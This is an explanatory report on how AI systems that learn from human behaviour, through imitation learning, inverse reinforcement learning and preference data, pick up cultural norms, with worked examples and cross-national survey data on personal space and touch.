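# Cultural norms in AI systems that learn from human behaviour

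## How machines learn values from behaviour

Many AI systems learn how to act from records of what people do. A delivery robot can learn to move through a crowd from recordings of pedestrians, and a chatbot learns which answers to give partly from people's choices between answers. The records reflect people's habits, including ones that nobody set out to teach, such as how close to pass a stranger, whom to touch and when to offer help. Those habits differ between societies, and developers often use a system far from where its data was collected.

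A robot that learns from pedestrians in one country may have problems in another that engineers would not notice by testing it at home. *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) introduces its research with a hypothetical case like this, in which a service robot trained on the movements of American pedestrians is used in a public space in Israel. Strangers in the US tend to avoid touching one another, while a light touch between strangers is not uncommon in Israel. The robot struggles to get through the crowd because people keep coming closer than the pedestrians in its training data did. A robot trained in Israel might, in turn, strike Americans as too aggressive. When Xiao and colleagues staged encounters between walkers at a university in each country, they found more full bumps in Israel than in the US.

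### From behaviour to training data

Behavioural data are records of what people did or chose, as opposed to rules that they stated. Developers use them in three main ways.

In imitation learning, a developer trains a system on demonstrations, which are recordings of behaviour, so that it does what the demonstrator did in the same situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is hard to specify but easy to show. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the task as prediction. The developer records pairs of a situation *s* (camera images, the position of the robot's arm) and the action *a* that the demonstrator took. The developer then adjusts the policy π, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Formally, training minimises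 the sum of −log π(*a* | *s*) over all the recorded pairs. This sum does not measure whether the actions were good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the method assumes the demonstrator acted optimally, but what counts as optimal manners depends largely on some group's expectations.

Behaviour cloning also has a well-known weakness: one early mistake can lead the robot into situations that rarely appear in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026). A crowd that stands closer than any in the demonstrations could put a robot in such a situation even without an earlier mistake.

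Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the aim behind observed behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides imitation learning into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that learn its hidden objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how desirable each situation is, and the system learns by trial and error to collect reward. In IRL, the system observes behaviour and works out a reward function that would explain it. The University of Washington illustrates the difference with tennis in its account of an IRL experiment. A robot could earn reward for each point it scores, or it could watch professionals and infer that they are trying to score points. More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour, which limits what can be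 inferred with IRL.

Drivers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when they choose a route, without telling anyone how. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers inferred those weights from about 110 million recorded trips. They compared their model with a system that picked the fastest route after adjusting for hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of car trips on which the suggested route exactly matched the driver's own rose from about 43% to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate. The gate is never closed, and the model learned from drivers' trips to send people through it.

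Google's researchers trained a separate reward model for each region and found that the models did worse in other regions. They interpreted the drop as a sign of local preferences. But roads also differ between regions, so the drop doesn't measure drivers' preferences alone.

The remaining route is preference data, which record people's choices between a system's outputs. For example, a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices, then trains the chatbot towards answers that this second model scores highly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls learning from preferences the de facto method for aligning language models in post-training, the stage after initial training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually also includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers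 to instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a public dataset in which 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked answers by their own preferences, values and interests. The paper notes that annotators, the people who do the ranking, often follow an external rubric instead, so their data mix their own judgement with somebody else's rules.

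Text records behaviour too. Letters, forum quarrels and product reviews show people apologising, refusing and offering help. According to the cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS, researchers have tracked how strictly Americans enforced social norms over time by counting words that suggest "tightness" or "looseness" in old texts. A language model that learns to predict such text picks up patterns of behaviour as well as grammar. It also learns from laws and etiquette manuals, which state rules explicitly.

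### Why developers do not simply write the rules

The alternative is for a designer to state what the system should do, either as a written code of conduct or as a number, such as a minimum distance that a robot must keep from everyone. This works for some things. Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez interviewed eight robot-navigation experts from industry and universities and asked them to rank ten common measures of a robot's performance among people. Avoiding collisions was the only measure they all thought important. Their priorities varied on the other measures, which are the ones that involve manners.

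A fixed distance also fails in practice. In *ACME*, a dataset of robots and pedestrians from five countries, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a robot with such a rule may do well where people are sparse. In a dense crowd, it is likely to stop because no path satisfies the rule, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. Drivers have lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, but pedestrians rely on conventions about how close is too close, which side of a corridor to take and how to yield in a tight space. Marpally and colleagues write that these conventions are "rarely explicitly documented". Much of what people know about touch and help is also rarely written down. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist who worked on the University of Washington experiment, says that the values children learn are more "caught" than "taught".

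There are also engineering reasons for machines to learn from human behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that specifying the right action for every possible state takes a lot of manual work and is sometimes intractable, while learning by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. A care robot, for example, could injure a frail patient while learning how much handling the patient can bear.

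Rules still reflect a culture when they are written down. A robot that always keeps to the right will fit in among pedestrians in the United States, Spain and Germany, but will be on the wrong side in Singapore, Japan and India. Written principles for language models have the same problem. Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a short list of principles, has included an instruction to prefer the response least likely to offend "a non-western audience", which treats many different audiences as one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites that line as an example of how the method compresses many perspectives into a prompt. People can at least read a written rule and object to it, whereas a norm that a system absorbed from recordings may go unnoticed until someone reacts to it, for example by stepping back from a robot.

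### Norms, values and places

A norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, such as passing strangers on the right on a pavement. A value is something a person or group treats as worth pursuing, such as respect for the old. One value may explain many norms, even opposite ones, since people can show respect by keeping their distance or by embracing. Researchers use "value" in different senses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares language models with Europeans' survey answers, distinguishes a narrow, abstract sense, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, from a wider one that includes stances on value-laden topics. The choice matters because, on Schwartz's basic values, country was not the most prominent divide between people the models served better and worse.

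Culture consists of the norms, values and habits that people in a group pick up from one another. A difference between two sets of recordings is not necessarily cultural. Marpally and colleagues recorded part of their data in a Japanese science museum, where visitors walked slowly, in part because they were looking at the exhibits. A developer would be wrong to treat that pace as a Japanese norm.

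A locale is the place and community in which a system is used, and it may be much smaller than a country. Xiao and colleagues point out that families and workplaces have their own norms, as communities and countries do. A hospital ward and the street outside it, for example, are different locales. Cultural skew means that a system's behaviour is closer to some groups' norms than to others'. Transfer means using a system in one society when it learned its behaviour in another, as with the American robot in Israel.

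Debates about such systems often treat three questions as one: whose behaviour the developers recorded, what the system learned from it, and how people elsewhere receive the result. An answer to one does not settle the others. Recordings of Americans might teach a robot how much distance Americans keep from each other, or only how to avoid hitting people. The robot may also learn effects of the recording method, which can be mistaken for national manners. In the *ACME* data, operators who steered robots from a distance in Singapore and Spain used phrases like "Excuse me" far more often than operators in Japan. Marpally and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, since the operators in Japan walked along holding a suitcase-shaped robot, had better control of it, and spoke only when they had disturbed someone. People who don't mind a stranger brushing past may still dislike it from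 a machine, and no amount of pedestrian data will show that.

### The WEIRD criticism

Psychologists argued about whose behaviour can represent everyone's before AI developers did. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised behavioural scientists for making claims about humanity based on studies of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited a count of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Many were students on psychology courses. They estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in research as a random person from outside the West.

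A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere are much alike in the thing measured, or if the sample is near the middle of human variation. Henrich and colleagues name both conditions, and make the stronger claim that WEIRD people often fail the second because they are outliers on many measures. For example, OECS reports that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, is strongest in WEIRD settings and absent among foragers. Henrich and colleagues still expect humans to share a great deal, but doubt that the available samples can show which traits are shared. They also do not attribute every difference between populations to culture, since some may come from the environment or from genes.

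The samples have changed slowly. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) found that 59% of the samples in six leading journals in 2024 were still American. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, 2026) reports that 8.7% of the samples in British Psychological Society journals from 2021 to 2023 came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, defends convenience samples, made up of whoever is easiest to recruit, as critical to psychological science. That defence concerns basic research, which studies people to test a theory, so it does not easily extend to a robot that will copy their manners. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the imbalance in samples is harmful, but suggest that people in different societies may play economic games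 differently because they understand the situation differently, not because their psychology differs deeply. This objection is relevant to AI because a system that learns from records of game play could mistake people's understanding of the game for their values.

The criticism applies to training data because developers also apply a small group's behaviour to everyone, and their sources are often just as narrow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that preference data has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. Marpally and colleagues list 18 earlier pedestrian datasets, 17 of which each come from a single country. Research on how people respond to robots has a similar slant. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference. Among participants whose nationality the studies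 reported, 6,363 were American and 1,338 Japanese, and only 5.4% came from countries that were not high-income. Japan ranked second, so "Western" does not describe every skew. OECS also warns against dividing people into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, since the second group would have little in common.

Outsiders often cannot check who annotated the data for the largest language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis finding that reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. Google's first Gemini report mentions attention to diversity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) could not establish whether these included the preference data. *"Label from Somewhere"* (2026) argues that developers who treat annotators as interchangeable risk giving their models "false universals",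 averages that reflect the most numerous or most audible annotators.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Theory can establish what behaviour could reveal about values even with unlimited data. Surveys and observation measure how much norms of distance, touch and care differ, and how much of the difference country explains. If country explains little, transfer matters less than the Israeli case suggests. A controlled experiment can test whether a difference between groups carries over into what a machine learns, as *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) did with White and Latino players of a cooking game. Robot trials record how people react to a machine in person, and dataset audits show whose behaviour was recorded. Tests of language models, such as the comparison of five models with national populations in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), can detect skew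 in the answers, but they cannot by themselves show whether it came from the text, the annotators or the company's rubric.

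## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about values

Passengers on a crowded train stand closer together than most of them would like. They do so because the carriage is full, because they believe the next train will be at least as crowded, and in a few cases because they boarded the wrong carriage. A system that learned only from recordings of where they stood, and knew nothing else about trains, could wrongly conclude that they enjoy standing close together, because the recordings don't show these reasons.

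IRL therefore needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest behavioural model is that people always take the best action available to them. Most others allow for some error.

### The maximum-entropy model

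Much IRL uses a behavioural model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to predict the routes of taxi drivers. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option:

P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, a whole sequence of situations (which researchers call states) and actions. f(ζ) is a list of counts that describe the path, such as the miles it covers on each type of road and the number of left turns. θ is a list of weights, one for each count, which the system has to learn. The path's total reward, θ·f(ζ), is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight. Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes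 from a principle in statistics, which is to choose the probabilities that reproduce the recorded averages without adding any further assumptions.

Suppose people cross a station hall by one of two routes. The direct route is 20 metres long and passes close to a stranger, while the detour is 30 metres long and passes nobody. If each metre has a weight of −0.1 and each close pass a weight of −2, the direct route has a total reward of −4 and the detour −3. The model predicts that people take the detour 73% of the time.

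Training starts from a guess at the weights. The program calculates how often someone with those weights would visit each state, and compares this with how often the recorded people did. If people passed close to strangers more often than the model predicts, training reduces the penalty for close passes. Each step moves the weights in the direction f̃ − Σ D(*s*) f(*s*), where f̃ is the average count in the recordings, D(*s*) is the expected number of visits to state *s* under the current weights, and f(*s*) describes that state. Training stops when the two terms match.

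Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. They point out that once the model's averages match the drivers', the model performs as well as the drivers do, whatever weights the drivers really have. Good route predictions therefore do not show that the learned weights are the drivers' own.

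### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose the recordings from the station hall show people taking each route half the time. The model reproduces this split whenever one close pass counts the same as ten extra metres, which is true for many pairs of weights. The table lists four of these pairs, with the share of people each predicts will take the detour in this hall and in a second hall, where the detour adds only two metres.

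| Weight per metre | Weight per close pass | Detour adds 10 metres | Detour adds 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 50% | 69% |
| −0.3 | −3 | 50% | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.1 | +1 | 50% | 31% |

In the first two rows, people dislike both walking and passing close to strangers. In the third, they care about neither, and in the last, they like both. More recordings from the first hall would not help us choose between the rows.

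Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem when they formalised IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called it "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, since no action is then better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but people's real reasons may be less clear-cut. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

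People's mistakes make it even harder to infer their values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

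Three explanations fit any behaviour, including that of a passenger pressed against a stranger. The passenger may want nothing and stand there regardless. He may want to do exactly what he is doing, and do it perfectly. Or he may want the opposite and get it wrong every time.

Scientists usually dismiss such explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure the absurd explanations are simple, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases needs a longer program. Another explanation of the same behaviour, in which every want is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of each, is about the same length as the realistic one. Part of the argument is informal,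 because the length of a program depends on the programming language and the two have to assume a "reasonable" one.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning, which observation cannot supply. People seem to have such assumptions already, since they judge one another to be irrational and often agree on those judgments. It is less clear that people in different societies agree. Where custom requires a guest to refuse food twice before accepting, a developer from elsewhere might treat the refusals as noise, or as evidence that the guest did not want the food.

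Milder errors in the behavioural model can also matter. Skalse and Abate studied which errors three standard models tolerate, including a version of the maximum-entropy model. That model and another that allows for mistakes tolerate a wrong guess about how random people's choices are. None of the three reliably tolerates a wrong guess about how people weigh the future against the present, or about what their actions lead to. Even a slight error of either kind can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which the error in the inferred reward shrank as the behavioural model became more accurate. But such errors do occur in standard models. Most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that people give extra weight to the immediate present.

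### Watching people in more than one setting

The natural test is to watch the same passengers on an empty train. If they spread out, they were not standing close by choice. The same approach works for the station halls. The four sets of weights give matching predictions for the first hall, but their predictions for the second range from 31% to 92%, so recordings from both halls would rule most of them out.

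*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves conditions under which observing two people in sufficiently different environments determines their reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. Both people must have the same reward function, which is a problem when comparing cultures. If a developer recorded one person in Argentina and another in Romania, the method would attribute every difference in their behaviour to their surroundings, even if their norms differed. The developer would therefore need to observe people from the same group in different environments.

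Variety can also come from changing a person's company. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) try to separate what someone wants for themselves from their concern for others. They assume that each person *i* acts on an effective reward

R(*i*) = r(*i*) + λ(*i*) × (the average of the others' r)

where r is a person's own reward and λ is their altruism. A purely selfish person has a λ of 0. Someone with a λ of 1 gives the others' welfare the same weight as their own, and someone with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

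A cook who keeps away from the stove may dislike cooking, or may be leaving it free for a colleague who enjoys it. An observer who sees the cook with only that colleague can't tell which explanation is right. If the cook also works with somebody who has no interest in the stove, the two explanations predict different behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing each person in two groups is enough to determine everyone's altruism exactly, and their own rewards up to a constant, provided that people behave differently enough in the two groups.

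They tested the idea on simulated players in randomly generated games. On a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 from recordings of the players in several groups, and 0.352 from the same number of recordings of a single group. Having several groups mattered less for another method, whose error rose only from 0.040 to 0.059, but that method was less reliable in games with four players.

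A second test used a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. All three were selfish or slightly hostile to their colleagues. The researchers used recordings of them to build an artificial partner whose altruism could be set, then measured the gap between the other chef's results with this partner and with an ideal one. The error was 0.025 with recordings of all three pairings and 0.330 with recordings of one. It was 0.548 for behaviour cloning, which could only repeat the behaviour in the recordings. With a competing method that failed to separate altruism from the chefs' own rewards, making the partner more altruistic did not help the other chef and sometimes did harm.

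The proof assumes that people know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The first assumption is reasonable among colleagues, but not among strangers. The second conflicts with the many norms that specify whom a person should help. The simulated chefs also acted close to optimally, and real people may not. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection therefore still applies. If nothing is known about how people plan, observing them in more settings may not reveal what they want, because someone who wants the opposite of what an ordinary person wants, and always acts against those wants, behaves just like the ordinary person in every setting.

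### Pooling two groups

The recordings discussed so far come from people who share a reward function or who are identified to the system. Developers often pool data instead, training one model on recordings from several groups without marking who belongs to which.

Preferred distance from a stranger gives a simple example. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* reports averages of about 79 cm in Argentina and 140 cm in Romania, from a survey by Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, that asked people to mark a distance on a drawing. Suppose a robot learns a single distance *x* from such data, with 90% of the records from Argentines and 10% from Romanians. A common training method minimises the squared error, which here means choosing the *x* that makes

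0.9(*x* − 79)² + 0.1(*x* − 140)²

as small as possible. The answer is the weighted average, 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 140, or about 85 cm. That is 6 cm further away than the average Argentine prefers and 55 cm too close for the average Romanian. People also vary within each country, but this does not change the result, since minimising squared error always leads to the average of all the records.

A learner that copies the most common behaviour would stay at about 79 cm, assuming that most Argentines are near their own average. It would be 61 cm too close for the average Romanian, and the Romanian records would have no effect on it. The two learners differ more as the groups become more equal in size. With 40% Romanian records, the other learner would settle near 103 cm, which suits neither group, while the copying learner would probably still be at 79 cm. Once Romanians were a clear majority, the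 copying learner would jump to about 140 cm.

Behaviour cloning can also produce a robot that picks its distance at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. It would stop at around 79 cm nine times in ten and at around 140 cm one time in ten, whoever was in front of it, so a Romanian would get the right distance only occasionally, by chance.

Collecting more data in the same proportions would not fix any of these errors. Labelling each record with its country would let the squared-error learner learn 79 cm for one group and 140 cm for the other, though it would still miss the differences between people within a country. A robot could also start from an average and adjust to each person.

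### Preference data from a mixed group

Chatbot developers also pool their data when they train a model on the choices of many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data the model sees. If the developer stores only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, then the rater's culture, income and mood are all hidden context, and so are the instructions given to the rater's team.

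The standard method gives each answer *a* a score u(*a*) and assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability e^u(*a*) / (e^u(*a*) + e^u(*b*)). This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

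Suppose the same mixture of 90% Argentines and 10% Romanians compares robots that stop at 79, 85 and 140 cm, and everyone prefers whichever is closer to their ideal. On average, the robot at 79 cm wins 90% of its comparisons, the one at 85 cm wins 50% and the one at 140 cm wins 10%. The model therefore ranks 79 cm first. If people's discomfort grows with the square of the difference from their ideal, 85 cm gives the least average discomfort, but the comparisons do not record how uncomfortable anyone was.

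Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but very valuable to the poorer minority, so including it would do more good than harm on average. Because the training gives strong and weak preferences equal weight, the chatbot still learns to leave it out.

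But the Borda count can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer another. Suppose raters compare a blunt refusal, a softened refusal and no reply. Sixty per cent rank them in that order, while the other 40% put the softened refusal first, no reply second and the blunt refusal last. The blunt refusal wins 60% of its comparisons. The softened refusal wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of its comparisons with no reply, an average of 70%. It therefore comes first, although most raters prefer the blunt refusal. If the developer had left out the no-reply option, the blunt refusal would have won. The outcome depends on which answers the developer compared as well as on who the raters were.

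It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer silence to the softened refusal, the softened refusal's average would fall to 40% and the blunt refusal would come first.

Preference learning sometimes ranks answers in the same order as their average benefit, roughly when people's disagreements are of the same size and kind for every answer. Cultural differences are unlikely to be that uniform, since raters may agree about arithmetic but disagree about how to refuse a guest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Minimising squared error would recover it if raters scored each answer on a common scale. However, the average is not always the better guide, because it gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, which can be dangerous.

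They propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labels. The method can therefore detect an unlabelled mixture, but it does not identify who disagrees. The test also involved two sets of instructions, not two cultures.

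### After a move to another society

Copied actions and learned rewards tend to fail in different ways when a developer moves a system to another country. A robot that has copied Argentines will stop 79 cm from a stranger in Bucharest. If the stranger steps back, which people in the recordings may rarely have done, the robot might close the gap again. Copying transfers well if people in the new society do the same things in the same situations and the recordings include the situations that come up there. Where the norms differ, the developer needs local demonstrations.

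A system with a learned reward can work out new actions for new surroundings, which is one of the main reasons for using IRL. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, for example, tested rewards learned in one kitchen layout on six others. But the system may also pursue the wrong aim competently, in ways that nobody demonstrated. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity of the reward does no harm while the system stays in the environment where it learned. They also prove that safe transfer is not guaranteed once actions have different consequences.

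Other people's reactions are among those consequences. Suppose one stranger in ten steps back when someone passes close in the society where the developer made the recordings. One reward function gives a close pass 1 point if the stranger does not react and 0 points if the stranger steps back. Another gives 0 points for no reaction and 9 for stepping back. A close pass is worth 0.9 points on average under both, so the recordings fit both equally well. In a society where half of all strangers step back, a close pass is worth 0.5 points under the first function and 4.5 under the second. If a wide pass is worth 0.6 points under both functions in both societies, a robot with the first function will start to keep its distance, while a robot with the second will keep passing close even to people who dislike being passed that way.

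A learned reward transfers well to a new society only if it reflects what the recorded people cared about and people in the new society care about it too. The system also needs an accurate model of how people there react. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how to learn a transferable reward from several experts who want the same thing in environments that work differently. Even with several experts, it treats exact transfer as unrealistic when data is limited.

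Whether a reward function works in other countries also depends on what it measures. One that rewards standing 79 cm away will fit few places outside Argentina, while one that rewards the other person seeming at ease could also work in Romania, if the robot can recognise unease there. Both explain the behaviour equally well in recordings of Argentines standing comfortably 79 cm apart. To tell them apart, a developer would need recordings that show what people do when the usual distance makes the other person uncomfortable.

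## Surveys of personal space and touch

Much of the research on personal space starts from Edward Hall, an American anthropologist who in 1966 divided the distance between two people into four zones. Sorokowska and colleagues give his zones in centimetres:

| Zone | Distance | Typical use | What people perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0–46 cm | Close relationships | Body heat and smell, with blurred vision |
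| Personal | 46–122 cm | Friends | Clear vision |
| Social | 122–210 cm | More formal dealings | Sight and hearing only |
| Public | Over 210 cm | No personal contact | Louder voices, little eye contact |

Sources differ on where Hall's public zone begins. Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020), in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, put it at 12 feet, or about 366 cm.

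Hall thought culture mattered more than anything else in people's choice of distance. He divided the world into "contact" cultures (Southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries), where people stand close and touch often, and "noncontact" cultures (North America, Northern Europe and Asia), where they do neither. The evidence was thin. Many early studies compared foreign and native students in the United States, and the foreign students may already have adapted to American habits. Results for Asia were mixed, and nobody had studied preferred distances in Africa.

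### Preferred distances in 42 countries

The averages for Argentina and Romania in the previous section come from a survey of 8,943 people in 42 countries, which Sorokowska and colleagues carried out in 2013. Participants saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being A and marked how close B could come before a conversation became uncomfortable, if B were a stranger, an acquaintance or someone close to them. The researchers chose a drawing because it needed few words. To avoid relying on students, they recruited residents through advertisements and personal contacts and in shopping centres.

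In the ranking for strangers reported by MinnPost, Argentines accepted the closest approach, at about 79 cm, and Romanians wanted the most space, at about 140 cm. People in Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria came next after Argentines, while those in Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda wanted the most space after Romanians. These distances are approximate because the main paper shows the country averages only in a chart, which Gokmen and colleagues had to measure with image software to get the figures.

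Argentina and Peru fit Hall's classification, but Saudi Arabia does not. As an Arab country, it would be expected near the close end, yet it had the third-largest distance of the 42 countries. The United States, which Hall classed as noncontact, had the thirteenth-smallest, at about 89 cm. Hall's zones also fit poorly. An American or Argentine talking to a stranger at the average preferred distance would be well inside the zone Hall assigned to friends.

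Romania's place at the far end is based on 56 people, the smallest sample in the survey, and 48 of them were women. If Romanians' answers varied about as much as Croatians' did, chance alone would put the average off by no more than about 8 cm, much less than the 61 cm gap between Romania and Argentina. The number of women doesn't explain much of the gap either, since women in the survey as a whole preferred only about 4 cm more distance than men did. A larger concern is that 56 people recruited this way may not resemble other Romanians.

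How far people in a country stand from strangers is also a weak predictor of how far they stand from people they are close to. Romanians, who kept strangers furthest away, were among those who let close friends and relatives come nearest. People in Norway, Iran and the Czech Republic also came much closer to those they knew well. Across the survey, the distance for strangers correlated at 0.69 with the distance for acquaintances, but at only 0.38 with the distance for close persons. A system that learned only from strangers in the street would therefore learn little about how the same people behave with their families.

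Sorokowska and colleagues tested six characteristics of countries that might explain differences in preferred distance, including wealth, collectivism and the burden of parasites. Only temperature had a detectable effect. With each extra degree of average annual temperature, people preferred to be 0.8 cm closer to strangers but 1.3 cm further from intimates. The researchers suggest that people in cold places may stay near intimates for warmth, or that people in hot places may keep even intimates at a distance to avoid infection. Their data give little support to the second idea, because the burden of parasites had no detectable effect. Temperature also varies with much else about a country, so it may not be the cause.

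The paper reports overall averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons. These figures match the intercepts of its statistical models, which are the values the models predict when all their other variables are set to zero, rather than averages of people's answers. The figure for strangers also cannot be a world average, because thirteen countries averaged about 89 cm or less and none averaged much above 140 cm.

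*Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* (Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj, 2021) gives figures for 614 people in Croatia. On average, they preferred a distance of 109 cm from strangers, 90 cm from acquaintances and 76 cm from close persons. The standard deviation for strangers, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average, was 29 cm. If the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of Croatians preferred less than 80 cm or more than 138 cm, and the interval between those distances covers almost the whole range of national averages, from Argentina to Romania.

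### Touch in 45 countries

A later survey covered touch that expresses affection. Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues (2021), in *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships*, asked 14,478 people in 45 countries whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged certain people in the past week. Small pictures illustrated the four types of touch. The researchers counted an answer only if the respondent had seen the person that week, and left out countries with fewer than 30 such respondents, so the results for partners, for example, come from 7,300 people in 38 countries.

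In the average country, 92.6% of people had touched their partner in at least one of the four ways. The figure was 91.4% for their youngest child, about 80% for a female friend and 62.7% for a male friend. The lowest national figures were 57.4% for partners (China), 43.2% for female friends (South Korea) and 29.3% for male friends (Poland).

The type of touch often differed more than the amount. The table shows what people in five countries reported about female friends.

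| Country | Any of the four | Embraced | Stroked | Hugged | Kissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 92% | 69% | 21% | 38% | 75% |
| Germany | 95% | 90% | 34% | 73% | 10% |
| Portugal | 91% | 58% | 44% | 48% | 80% |
| Sweden | 86% | 65% | 39% | 79% | 17% |
| South Korea | 43% | 30% | 34% | 25% | 4% |

Belgians and Germans are nearly identical in the first column, but three-quarters of the Belgians had kissed a female friend that week, compared with a tenth of the Germans. Some of those kisses were probably greetings on the cheek, which are as much about manners as affection. A single scale from contact to noncontact would miss this difference, and so would a dataset that recorded only whether two people touched.

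To look for causes, the researchers counted how many of the four types of touch each person had used, and called this the diversity of touch. People in warmer countries used more types with partners and friends. People in less religious countries used more with partners, and people in less conservative countries used more with male friends. Among individuals, younger and less conservative people reported more diverse touch in every relationship, and women reported more than men with friends and children. Swedish couples used 94% of the types on average, compared with 79% in El Salvador, although older research had described northern Europeans as avoiding touch and Central Americans as valuing it.

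Some of the survey's figures are doubtful. Only 24.4% of Chinese respondents had touched their youngest child, compared with more than 85% in every other country. The Chinese who answered this question were on average ten years younger than respondents elsewhere. Some may not have been parents, or someone else may have been looking after their child. The researchers left China out of their analysis of diversity because this result was so far from the rest.

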